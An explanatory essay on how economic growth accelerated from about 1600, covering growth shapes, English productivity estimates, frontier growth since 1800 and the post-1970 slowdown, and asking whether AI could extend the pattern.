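# Accelerating economic change since 1600 and whether the pattern extends to AI

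## The question and the concepts it needs

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime, and it mostly fed more people at much the same standard of living. That changed some time in the last 200 to 400 years. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of productivity growth in England to 1600. Industrialisation brought faster growth from about 1800, and world output now doubles roughly every twenty years.

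If machines come to do a large share of human work, including research, growth might speed up again, continuing the pattern of the last few centuries. It might also stay about where it has been for a century, or do something without precedent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns published forecasts into growth scenarios, and the forecasts differ widely. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of this decade. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates put AI's contribution at about 0.12% a year. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output nearly fourteenfold, while ten years of an extra 0.12% would add a little over 1%.

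The dispute stems from two facts that Davidson (2021) presents in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The growth rate of the world economy has risen a great deal over the centuries, but income per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly steady 2% a year for about 150 years.

### What the terms measure

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, so an economy whose output goes from 100 to 103 has grown by 3%. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double at that rate. At low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, or about 23 years at 3% and 35 years at 2%. At 30% a year, the threshold above which Davidson speaks of "explosive growth", the rule is less accurate, and output doubles in a little over two and a half years. Small differences in annual growth become large over a century, in which 1% a year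 multiplies output by 2.7, 2% by 7 and 3% by 19. Some growth rates are given per decade instead. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity in England grew by 2% a decade after 1600, and at that pace it takes 350 years to double.

Total output is everything an economy produces, and output per person is that total divided by the population. If the population grows by 1% and output per person by 2%, total output grows by about 3%. Total output can multiply over a very long time while output per person barely rises. This can happen in a Malthusian economy, where higher incomes raise the population and the extra people then push incomes back down because land is fixed.

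Gross world product is the world's total output. In 2019, about 7.62 billion people produced an average of $9,663 each, or about $73.6 trillion in total. These figures are in the inflation-adjusted 1990 dollars used in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Roodman's series goes back to prehistory and clearly shows the Malthusian pattern. Between 10,000 BCE and 1600 CE, gross world product rose more than two-hundredfold, while output per person rose by only slightly more than 50%.

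Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined: labour, land and capital (machines and buildings). If a farm harvests 102 tonnes instead of 100 from the same fields, with the same workers and tools, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%. Economists usually use it to measure technical progress, although it includes all growth in output that the inputs don't explain, such as growth due to good weather. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to ask how much of past American growth came from automation.

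A frontier economy is the country, or group of countries, with the highest technology and income per person at a given time. Most authors use the United States for the modern period; Roodman uses France, where good records start in 1280. The frontier is treated separately because countries behind it can grow by copying. A country with $10,000 per person that grows at 7% a year can reach $60,000 in about 26 years using methods that already exist. A frontier country already at $60,000 has nobody to copy, so its growth has to come from new methods. This makes it a better place to study how a new technology affects growth.

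### Three shapes of growth

An economy with an output of 100 that is growing at 1% a year reaches 800 after three doublings.

In exponential growth, output grows by the same percentage each year. At 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years. Each doubling adds more than the last (starting from 100, the first adds 100 and the third adds 400), which is probably why people use "exponential" for anything that rises quickly.

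In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose it rises in strict proportion, so that output grows by 1% a year when it stands at 100, 2% at 200 and 4% at 400. Starting from 100, the first doubling takes 50 years, rather than the 70 it would take at a constant 1%, because the rate rises along the way. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before: 25 years, then 12.5, and so on. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 100, so under this formula output reaches infinity in year 100.

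In stepwise growth, the growth rate stays fixed for a long period and then jumps to a new fixed level. Suppose an economy grows at 1% a year for two doublings and at 4% from then on. The first two doublings take about 70 years each, and the third takes about 18. Someone measuring growth during the first 140 years would see no sign of the coming jump.

| Shape | Growth rate at 100, 200 and 400 | Years for each doubling | Output reaches 800 in year |
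|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1%, 1%, 1% | 70, 70, 70 | 210 |
| Hyperbolic | 1%, 2%, 4% | 50, 25, 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Stepwise | 1%, 1%, 4% | 70, 70, 18 | 158 |

The scale effect, written B, measures how strongly growth depends on size. The growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B. When B is 0, growth is exponential, and when B is 1, it follows the hyperbolic row of the table. Output also reaches infinity when B is between 0 and 1, which is easy to miss because growth accelerates more slowly. With B at 0.5, the same economy takes 59, 41 and 29 years for its three doublings and reaches infinity in year 200 instead of year 100. Roodman made this point in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an essay that mostly tests whether B equals 1. He argued that the important question is whether B is above 0.

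*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, where growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens if, for example, each doubling adds one percentage point to the growth rate, giving 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time they take still increases without limit. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth would actually reach infinity. A hyperbola may fit a long stretch of the record well and then fail as some limit comes near, just as an exponential fits a growing population until it runs out of room.

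Charts of long-run growth nearly always use a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary scale everything before the twentieth century looks flat, whatever happened in it, and all three shapes of growth look like the same hockey stick. If Roodman's gross world product were drawn on an ordinary chart one metre high, with 2019 at the top, output in 1820 would sit one centimetre above the bottom, and output in 10,000 BCE about a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. A logarithmic chart of the same height, running from 10,000 BCE to 2019, would show about fifteen and a half doublings of six and a half centimetres each, with 1820 at 57 centimetres.

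Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale because each doubling adds the same height and takes the same time. A steeper line means a higher growth rate. Hyperbolic growth curves upwards until it is nearly vertical. Stepwise growth is a series of straight segments, with a kink wherever the growth rate jumps.

### What the starting date does to the pattern

People see different patterns in the same figures, partly because they start in different years. The table gives average yearly growth calculated from Roodman's series. He has no world output figure for 1800 or 1900, so the table uses 1820 and 1913 instead.

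| Period | Gross world product, growth a year | Doubling time | Output per person, growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1600 | 0.05% | 1,500 years | 0.004% |
| 1600–1820 | 0.34% | 200 years | 0.06% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 years | 0.8% |
| 1913–2019 | 3.1% | 22 years | 1.7% |

In data starting in 10,000 BCE, the growth rate rises in every row, which suggests one long acceleration. It rises for output per person too, so the conflict between the two facts does not come only from comparing total output with income per person. In data from 1600 onward, the rate still rises, but without the slow millennia before it, the rise could equally be a single transition from near-stagnation to modern growth, spread over three centuries. From 1820, growth in world output speeds up, while income per person in the United States has grown at a steady average of 1.7% a year, on Roodman's figures.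 From 1913, there is no sustained acceleration. World output growth rose from 1.8% a year between 1913 and 1950 to 4.9% between 1950 and 1973, then fell to 3.4% between 1973 and 2019.

Choosing among these dates involves a trade-off, because an earlier start covers more history but relies on worse data. Roodman adopts error ranges from a historical population database of plus or minus 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For that earliest date he also has to assume an income per person, which he sets at a subsistence level of $400. His preferred estimate goes no further back because the numbers become "especially conjectural", as he writes in a plainer companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He also thinks that human development took on its modern character only with language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

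Roodman's result depends less on the oldest observations than on how often the data are sampled after 1950. When he drops the observations before 10,000 BCE, his estimate of the scale effect falls from 0.63 to 0.55, and the median year in which his fitted model reaches infinity moves from 2041 to 2047. Both estimates use one figure per decade after 1950. With yearly figures, the scale effect falls to 0.43 and the median year moves to 2073. Roodman prefers the decade figures because he thinks short-term ups and downs in the yearly ones may bias the estimate downwards.

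A harder problem, which better data would not solve, is how much weight to give each stretch of history. The five centuries since 1500 make up about 4% of the time since 10,000 BCE but contain more than half of the doublings in output, about eight compared with seven and a half before. In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that anyone who thinks growth depends on the size of the economy should give the two stretches roughly equal weight. Someone who thinks modern growth is a new kind of growth has little reason to do so, and will care mostly about what came after the change. The choice of a starting date therefore already depends on a theory of growth, even though the record was supposed to help choose between the theories.

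Davidson relies on the recent, better-measured decades to forecast the near future and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he looks.

### The main views

On one view, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy produces more ideas. On this view, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations around a single hyperbolic curve. Roodman's model is its most careful statistical version.

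In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) instead divides growth into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own typical growth rate. He asks whether a still faster era could follow.

Garfinkel finds the evidence at least as consistent with the modern rise in growth having been a one-off transition. If so, that rise gives little reason to expect another.

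Davidson attributes the acceleration to an ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raised output and more output supported more people to find ideas. In this account, the demographic transition, the change to smaller families as countries grew rich, broke the loop around 1880. Davidson argues that AI systems able to stand in for people could restore it.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the steady-growth view. In this view, keeping frontier growth at 2% took a succession of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, and AI may well be the next one.

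In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to hold it back. Weak links are tasks that are essential to production but improve slowly.

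## When productivity growth began in England

England is the natural place to look for the start of modern growth, because it industrialised first and its records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues use those records to estimate total factor productivity for every decade from 1250 to the 1860s. They find no growth between 1250 and 1590, about 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800, and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

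These rates are equivalent to 0.2% and 0.5% a year. Someone who lived from 1600 to 1660 would have seen productivity rise by about an eighth. Even at the later rate, productivity would take 140 years to double. Income per person in today's frontier economies grows by about 22% a decade, or 2% a year. Income per person and productivity aren't the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to show how gentle the early acceleration was. In 1850, with the railways already running, English productivity was only 95% above its level in 1500.

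### Reading productivity from wages and population

Nobody in 1300 measured what England produced, so the authors work from two things that did leave records: wages and the number of people. They begin with a simple economy in which people work a fixed amount of land. Output Y depends on productivity A, land Z and labour L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on land. Because the land doesn't grow, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If employers compete for workers, the wage W settles at what the last worker adds, which is (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, the labour demand curve:

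w = φ + a − αl

Here w, a and l are the logarithms of the wage, productivity and labour, and φ is a constant that absorbs the fixed quantity of land. On a graph of wages against labour, the line slopes downwards. A larger population moves the economy down the line, while higher productivity lifts the whole line. So if we know wages, population and the slope α, we can calculate productivity as the remainder.

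For wages, the authors use the pay of unskilled building workers, who were freer to choose their work than serfs in the countryside. For population before 1540, they use village and manor records. Fitting a line through all the points would give a biased estimate of the slope between wages and population, because higher productivity also raises the population in a Malthusian economy. The authors instead use the Black Death of 1348, which caused a fall in population unrelated to productivity. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. They estimate an α of 0.70, meaning that a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%.

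They also estimate the slope with a full Malthusian model in which population growth responds to income and plagues strike at random. This method uses the whole period instead of one catastrophe, and it produces a very similar productivity series.

In a made-up example, population and the wage both start at 100, and α is 0.70. A plague halves the population, and the wage rises to 162. That wage is still on the old line, so productivity has not changed, although workers are 62% better off. When the population recovers to 100, the wage returns to 100. Later the population doubles to 200 and the wage falls to 90. On the old line it would have fallen to 62, so productivity has risen by about 46% (90 divided by 62), although workers earn less than they did at the start.

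Real wages in England did not always move with productivity. They rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, mostly because plague had made workers scarce, and fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity grew. Historians call the stagnant wages of early industrialisation Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued that capitalists were taking the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause to population growth, which lowered wages about as fast as better production methods raised them.

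The same reasoning implies that productivity did not grow in the centuries before 1600. From 1300 to 1450, England's population fell by half and wages rose. From 1450 to 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If methods of production had improved in between, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more. After 1630, population and wages rose together, which could happen only if productivity had grown and shifted the line relating the two.

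Matching end points rule out only a net gain in productivity, which could have risen and then fallen back. At a slope of 0.70, halving the population should raise wages by 62%, but builders' wages had risen by 161% by 1440. The rest of the increase must come from a temporary rise in productivity, cheaper capital, or errors in the medieval population figures. The authors find small ups and downs in productivity during this period, but none lasted.

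### How firm the date is

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate when growth began using a model that allows average productivity growth to change twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. The model assigns a probability to each decade for the earlier change. The probability is highest in 1600, stays high for the next two decades and then drops. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that the change came before 1640 is 59%, and the chance that it came before 1680 is 73%, which leaves about one chance in four that growth began later. In slides from November 2022, they gave a 20% probability that there was no change at all before 1770.

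The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is also imprecise. The economist Michael Kremer used world population figures to argue that productivity had been rising slowly for hundreds of thousands of years. In a Malthusian economy, higher productivity leads to a larger population, so population growth can be used to estimate productivity growth. World population grew by about 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which implies productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade. At that rate, productivity doubles in roughly 1,750 years. The English estimate for the period has an error range of about minus 1% to plus 1% a decade, which is too wide to distinguish Kremer's slow growth from zero. This matters when judging whether growth came from a single long acceleration or a break from stagnation, because a hyperbolic curve requires growth this slow early on.

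The weakest assumption is probably that wages measured what workers produced. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, objects that it is very easy to fault the treatment of pre-modern England as a competitive market. Many people farmed under customary tenures or shared open fields and commons, and he cites what happened to women's wages after the Black Death as further evidence against it. *When Did Growth Begin?* responds that if employers always paid 20% less than workers were worth, for example, the estimates of productivity growth would not change, because a constant gap is absorbed into φ. A gap that narrowed over time would look like productivity growth, but the paper expects this error to be small as long as the narrowing was slow.

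That reply is less reassuring than it looks, because the productivity growth being measured was also slow. If builders earned 20% less than their worth in 1600 and their full worth by 1800, the method would overstate productivity growth by about 1% a decade, which is half the published estimate. Nobody knows whether the gap was that large, but serfdom had collapsed long before 1600, after the Black Death, which makes such a large change after 1600 less likely.

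If productivity had been rising for decades by 1688, the Glorious Revolution of that year cannot have started the growth. A well-known account credits growth to the revolution, which strengthened Parliament and the courts against the Crown. The estimates also show no jump afterwards. In the simplest model, productivity grew 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810. Robinson answers that 1688 was one step in a long process that already included Tudor state-building in the 1530s and a law against monopolies in 1623. He is also puzzled that productivity rose when it did, since the famous farming improvers came later and the cold climate of the time should have hurt harvests.

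### Why land explains much of the later speed-up

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, or about 1% a year. On the old labour demand curve, that increase would have cut wages by more than half, but wages rose. A model that keeps the curve's slope fixed can explain this only with a very large rise in productivity. Estimating such a model gives productivity growth of 16% a decade after 1800, or 1.5% a year.

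Their preferred explanation is that the line became flatter, because production came to depend less on land. Before coal, nearly all energy came from fields and forests, as food for workers, fodder for animals and firewood. Energy was therefore a weak link, limited by the supply of land. Figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley, which the authors reproduce, show how much coal loosened this limit.

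| England and Wales | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 231 | 1,835 |
| Share from coal | 11% | 50% | 61% | 92% |

The authors use land rents to measure the change. If land had stayed as essential, rents would have soared as workers and machines multiplied, but they rose only modestly after 1760. The authors infer that α, in a version of the model that includes capital, fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. Doubling both workers and capital on the same land, with no improvement in productivity, would raise output by 38% in the earlier economy and 64% in the later one. Allowing for this change lowers their estimate of productivity growth after 1800 from 16% a decade to 5%.

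A change in α also means that the factor A no longer works as a measure of productivity, because its growth would depend on arbitrary choices of unit, such as whether labour is counted in days or hours. The paper therefore uses an index that measures how much more the new methods would produce than the old ones from the same inputs. The index averages two comparisons, one using the earlier decade's inputs and one using the later decade's.

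Replacing firewood and horses with coal and steam is technical progress in the ordinary sense, but the authors accept that whether to call it productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed a model one uses. Output accelerated sharply on either reading, so the figure of 5% a decade does not make industrialisation a minor event. The lower figure means that much of the acceleration came from removing one constraint, and less from getting more out of every input.

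The model holds the importance of land fixed until 1760, because the data on capital start there. But by Wrigley's figures, coal's share of energy had already risen from about a tenth in 1560 to half in 1700, long before steam power was widespread. If coal was easing the shortage of land in the seventeenth century too, some of the 2% a decade was due to coal, as most of the 16% was. Something still changed around 1600, but part of that change may have been the growing use of coal, as it was after 1760.

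Most of the change in the paper's results between versions comes from how it treats land. The June 2021 draft kept α fixed, and the later versions let it fall.

| Version | Importance of land after 1760 | Growth per decade, first phase | Growth per decade, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2021 | Fixed | 4% (1600–1810) | 18% (after 1810) |
| Slides, November 2022 | Falls | 3% (1600–1760) | 4% (after 1760) |
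| Cambridge draft, probably 2023 | Falls | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) |
| Published article, 2025 | Falls | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) |

Assumptions about how many days people worked also matter, but less. If people worked more days a year after 1600, as the historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate, the supply of labour grew faster than the population. Explaining the same wages then requires higher productivity growth, and the published estimates rise to 3% and 6%. Using a different wage series or different medieval population figures makes little difference.

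Every version of the study by Bouscasse and colleagues dates the start of growth to 1600, but the versions support quite different accounts of what came next. The 2021 draft put productivity in 1850 about 440% above its level in 1500, while the article published in 2025 puts it 95% above. In 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues argued that their results contradicted a very gradual rise in growth and showed that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary. The published article describes the increase in productivity growth as gradual, and its error ranges for the two phases overlap, at 1% to 4% a decade for the first and 3% to 8% for the second. A sudden step in English productivity is much harder to make out in the 2025 article than in the 2021 draft, although the wage and population records are largely the same.

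### Rival estimates

The economic historian Gregory Clark built the most comprehensive earlier series. He estimated productivity from prices, using a weighted average of wages, land rents and returns on capital. If every input earns more in real terms, each must be producing more, so the average tracks productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues report that productivity in Clark's series was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to reconcile with the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850. Clark wrote that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy unless they were measurement error.

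There are good reasons to suspect measurement error. The better-known 2010 version of Clark's series contains a mistake, corrected in 2016, that produces a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Medieval rents are an even bigger problem, because they fall by 32% between 1250 and 1500 in the 2010 version but rise by 45% in the 2016 version. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid this problem by not using rents before 1760. Clark also had to divide national income among land, labour and capital using assumptions, such as that everyone who worked did so for 300 days a year throughout. The two sides disagree less about the date than their charts suggest. Clark places the change in the 1630s or 1640s, and Robinson calls the newer work largely a reaffirmation of an informal argument Clark had already made from wages and population.

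Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors disagree from the other direction. Their figures for output per person in Britain rise slowly but steadily from 1270, with no long stagnation before 1600. Part of the conflict could arise because output per person can rise without productivity. After a plague, the survivors have more land each and produce more per head with the same methods, and people can also raise their output by working more days. But by the early seventeenth century the population was back at its level of 1300, and on Humphries and Weisdorf's figures people were again working as many days as before the Black Death. Neither change can explain a lasting rise, so the disagreement about the medieval economy seems to be real.

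In the 1980s, the historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut the accepted estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution. Their work also changed the picture of the earlier period, though they had not studied it. The level of income at the end of the Industrial Revolution is better known than the path to it, so slower growth implies a higher starting point. If income per person stood at 200 after eighty years of 1% growth, it began at 90, but if growth was 0.5%, it began at 134. Britain must therefore have been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought, and some of its growth must have happened before then.

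The most useful evidence for 1600 comes from people's occupations. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi estimate that the share of workers in farming was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long, large fall around 1600. A country can move people out of farming only if each remaining farm worker feeds more people or if it imports food. This evidence does not depend on builders' wages or on any assumption about competitive markets. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi also find that output per worker began to rise at about that time in farming, industry and services, but this finding is less independent because it uses Broadberry's figures.

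### Earlier growth that faded

Other regions had grown before England did after 1600. The historian Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescences" for periods when a region prospered for generations and then stopped. His examples include ancient Greece and Rome, the Islamic golden age, Song China (960–1279) and the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic. In a plain-language essay on the English findings, Steinsson describes such episodes as lasting a few hundred years before living standards fell back to where they had been.

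The English estimates suggest that these episodes are compatible with the Malthusian account, because population growth held down wages only very weakly. Some historians have taken the episodes as evidence against that account. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, a doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. In their main model, the population took 356 years to recover half of its loss after a plague, compared with 115 years in the version where the number of working days changes. The range is wide, and in the main model the estimated response of population to income can't be told apart from zero. Earlier studies of England also found a slow recovery, with half-lives of 107 and 431 years.

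With so weak a drag, wages do not have to return to subsistence while productivity is growing. They rise until population growth cancels the gains, and the level at which this happens follows a short formula:

long-run log wage = μ / (αγ) + a constant

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ is the response of population growth to income. Faster productivity growth raises the wage ceiling, while greater dependence on land or a stronger population response lowers it. With the pre-industrial values from the version with changing working days, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% quadruples it.

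This is a possible account of how an efflorescence ends. Suppose productivity starts to grow at 3% a decade. With the 115-year half-life, wages are about 40% higher after a little over a century and still rising. If productivity then stops growing, the gains fade just as slowly, and people several generations later are still richer than their ancestors were before the growth began. An economy could therefore spend centuries above its old standard of living while remaining Malthusian. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity for England, not for Song China or the Dutch Republic, so their results don't show whether this happened in either place.

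For its first century and a half, English growth would have been hard to distinguish from one of these episodes, because it was slow and, according to the same model, heading for a ceiling at roughly twice the old wage. The Dutch comparison in particular suggests that good commercial institutions were not enough to bring about industrialisation. Historians credit both countries with impartial commercial courts, marine insurance and double-entry bookkeeping, but only England's growth in that period continued into industrialisation.

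In England, productivity growth did not falter, and land became less important after 1760, which raised the ceiling on wages much faster than wages could follow. In this version of the model, with α at its 1860 value of 0.22 instead of 0.49, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually multiply the wage by 18 instead of 4, even if the demographic transition had never happened and families had kept responding to income as they did in 1860. By 1860, the wage towards which the English economy was heading was more than five times what workers earned.

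## From industrialisation to steady growth, 1800 to today

Britain replaced the Netherlands as the country with the highest income per person around 1780, and the United States replaced Britain around 1880.

The Maddison Project continues Angus Maddison's work of estimating national incomes far into the past. Its current release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The growth rates below come from figures by decade in an earlier OECD chapter by Bolt and van Zanden, whose data end in 2016. Incomes are in 2011 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

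| Period | Leading country | Income per person, start and end | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1850 | Britain | $3,306 to $4,332 | 0.9% |
| 1850–1870 | Britain | $4,332 to $5,829 | 1.5% |
| 1870–1900 | United States | $4,803 to $8,038 | 1.7% |
| 1900–1950 | United States | $8,038 to $15,240 | 1.3% |
| 1950–1970 | United States | $15,240 to $23,958 | 2.3% |
| 1970–2000 | United States | $23,958 to $45,886 | 2.2% |
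| 2000–2016 | United States | $45,886 to $53,015 | 0.9% |

Growth at the frontier clearly sped up during the nineteenth century. Since 1870 it has gone up and down without a lasting rise.

American income grew elevenfold between 1870 and 2016, or 1.7% a year, slightly below the usual figure of 2%. Part of the gap comes from Bolt and van Zanden's decision to raise their estimates of early American income, after a study of 1907–1909 put American income 26% above British income, a bigger lead than in Maddison's original series. Without that correction, the starting point would be lower and the long-run growth rate would be about 1.8%. According to its documentation, which Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* page reproduces, the 2023 release adjusts the British series instead, so the exact American rate may depend on the release.

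Growth was steady only over long periods. American growth averaged anywhere from 0.5% a year in the 1910s and 1920s to 2.9% in the 1960s. Davidson points out that the steady trend is also less striking outside the United States. British income grew by 0.8% a year between 1870 and 1950 and by 1.9% between 1950 and 2016, so someone with only British data would probably conclude that growth was still speeding up in the late twentieth century.

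### Why world output grew fastest after 1950

World output can grow because the frontier advances, poorer countries catch up with it, or the population rises. The next table separates these three sources of growth. Frontier growth is American growth in output per person, and catch-up is world growth in output per person minus American growth, both from Bolt and van Zanden's figures. Population growth is based on assumed world totals of about 1.6 billion in 1900, 2.5 billion in 1950, 3.7 billion in 1970, 6.1 billion in 2000 and 7.5 billion in 2016.

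| Period | Frontier | Catch-up | Population | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 1.3% | −0.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 2.3% | +0.6% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1970–2000 | 2.2% | −0.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 2000–2016 | 0.9% | +1.6% | 1.3% | 3.8% |

World growth rose by about three percentage points after 1950, and faster growth at the frontier accounts for only one of those points. The rest came in roughly equal parts from population growth and from other countries, which had been falling behind the United States but began to catch up. Between 1950 and 1970, Japanese income per person grew fivefold, or 8.4% a year, and Western Europe's rose from 48% of the American level to 67%.

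Catching up ends when there is little left to copy, and Western Europe's income has stayed near 70% of the American level since 1980. Bolt and van Zanden attribute part of the remaining gap to Europeans working less. The catch-up column turns negative after 1970 because income in the former Soviet Union fell by about a third in the 1990s, and Africa and Latin America had long periods of poor growth. The column is also biased downward because population grew fastest in poor countries, which pulls down the world average even if every country is growing.

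Catch-up growth then resumed on a larger scale in China and India. Weighted by population, average growth across countries was 4.2% a year in 2000–2010, the fastest decade on record, compared with 3.5% in the 1960s, though the 1960s remain the peak when countries are weighted by output. The average person therefore experienced accelerating growth up to 2010, while growth slowed in the country with the most advanced technology.

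### The slowdown after 1970

In the first table, American growth from 1970 to 2000 looks nearly as fast as in the two decades before, but output per hour of work slowed much earlier than income per person. The economist Robert Gordon gives both measures in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

| United States, growth a year | 1870–1920 | 1920–1970 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
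| Output per hour | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

Between 1920 and 1970, Americans took part of their gains as shorter working hours. After 1970, hours per person rose, mainly because more women took paid jobs, and the extra hours hid much of the productivity slowdown. Total factor productivity growth slowed even more, to barely a third of its 1920–1970 rate. Productivity growth revived once, from roughly 1994 to 2004, which Gordon attributes to computers and the internet.

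Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because a cluster of inventions changed nearly every part of daily life at once. Electric light, running water, sewers, the car, the telephone and modern medicine arrived within a few decades of each other, although some took much longer to reach most homes and factories. Many of these changes could happen only once, such as freeing households from carrying water from a well. Progress since 1970 has been quick in entertainment, communication and computing, but these make up a smaller part of what people do and spend money on.

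The evidence for a slowdown in productivity is stronger than the evidence for an exceptional century of income growth. In Bolt and van Zanden's corrected series, American income per person grew by 1.7% a year both from 1920 to 1970 and from 1970 to 2016. Gordon's finding that growth was faster from 1920 to 1970 depends partly on the estimate of income in 1920, which the correction changed.

His argument also works better as an account of the past than as a forecast. Every great invention, including steam, happens only once, and growth continued after steam because other inventions followed. A forecast of slow growth needs a separate reason to think that no comparable inventions are coming.

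### What GDP leaves out

The main objection to the claim that growth has slowed is that national accounts miss much of the benefit of new and better goods. The economist William Nordhaus gave the best-known example in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which an old-style 100-watt bulb gives in about forty minutes.

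| Year | Source of light | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Tallow candle | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | Electric filament lamp | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | Compact fluorescent lamp | Under half a second |

An ordinary price index misses most of this fall. It tracks the price of candles, then lamp oil, then electricity. When people switch from one to the next, the index links the new price series to the old one as though a dollar spent on either bought the same amount of light, so it leaves out the gain from switching. Nordhaus estimated that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

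Light is only a small part of spending, so he also made a rough estimate for the whole economy by assuming that other goods had hidden gains of various sizes. Conventional figures had real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, while his low estimate was 40-fold and his high estimate 190-fold. These are yearly growth rates of 1.3%, 1.9% and 2.7%, so the hidden gains could be as large as the measured ones. The range is very wide because it rests on guesses about which goods resemble light.

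Hidden gains raise growth in every period, however, so they change the pattern only if they were larger in some periods than in others. To explain away the slowdown in output per hour, the growth that statisticians missed would have to be 1.2 percentage points a year higher after 1970 than before. That extra growth alone would have put true output about 70% above measured output by 2014. Free internet services and better phones are surely worth something, but hardly that much. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf looked for such an effect in the further slowdown after 2004. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), they found that errors in measuring computers and software had been at least as large during the preceding boom.

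But Gordon thinks national accounts missed more before 1970, when they ignored most of the value of clean water, electric light and lower child mortality, than they have since. That would make the later slowdown larger than it looks. Data on light only partly support this. The work needed to buy light fell by about 3% a year in the nineteenth century and by about 8% a year between 1900 and 1992, but comparing only 1900 with 1992 doesn't show whether the fall was faster before or after 1970.

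### Change measured without money

Physical measures avoid the problem of prices, though each covers only a small part of life. Some of the best-known sped up for a century or more and then levelled off around 1970.

The energy researcher Vaclav Smil estimates that world energy use roughly doubled during the nineteenth century and more than doubled again by 1950. It then grew by about 4% a year until 1970, and has grown by about 2% a year since. Part of the fast growth between 1950 and 1970 was catch-up, as with output. In the United States, energy use per person peaked in the 1970s and is now roughly a fifth lower.

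Travel speed stopped rising even more abruptly. A stagecoach in the 1830s travelled at perhaps 15 kilometres an hour, and within a generation express trains were several times faster. The Boeing 707, which entered airline service in 1958, cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour, and airliners today fly no faster. Concorde flew at more than twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it carried few people and had no successor.

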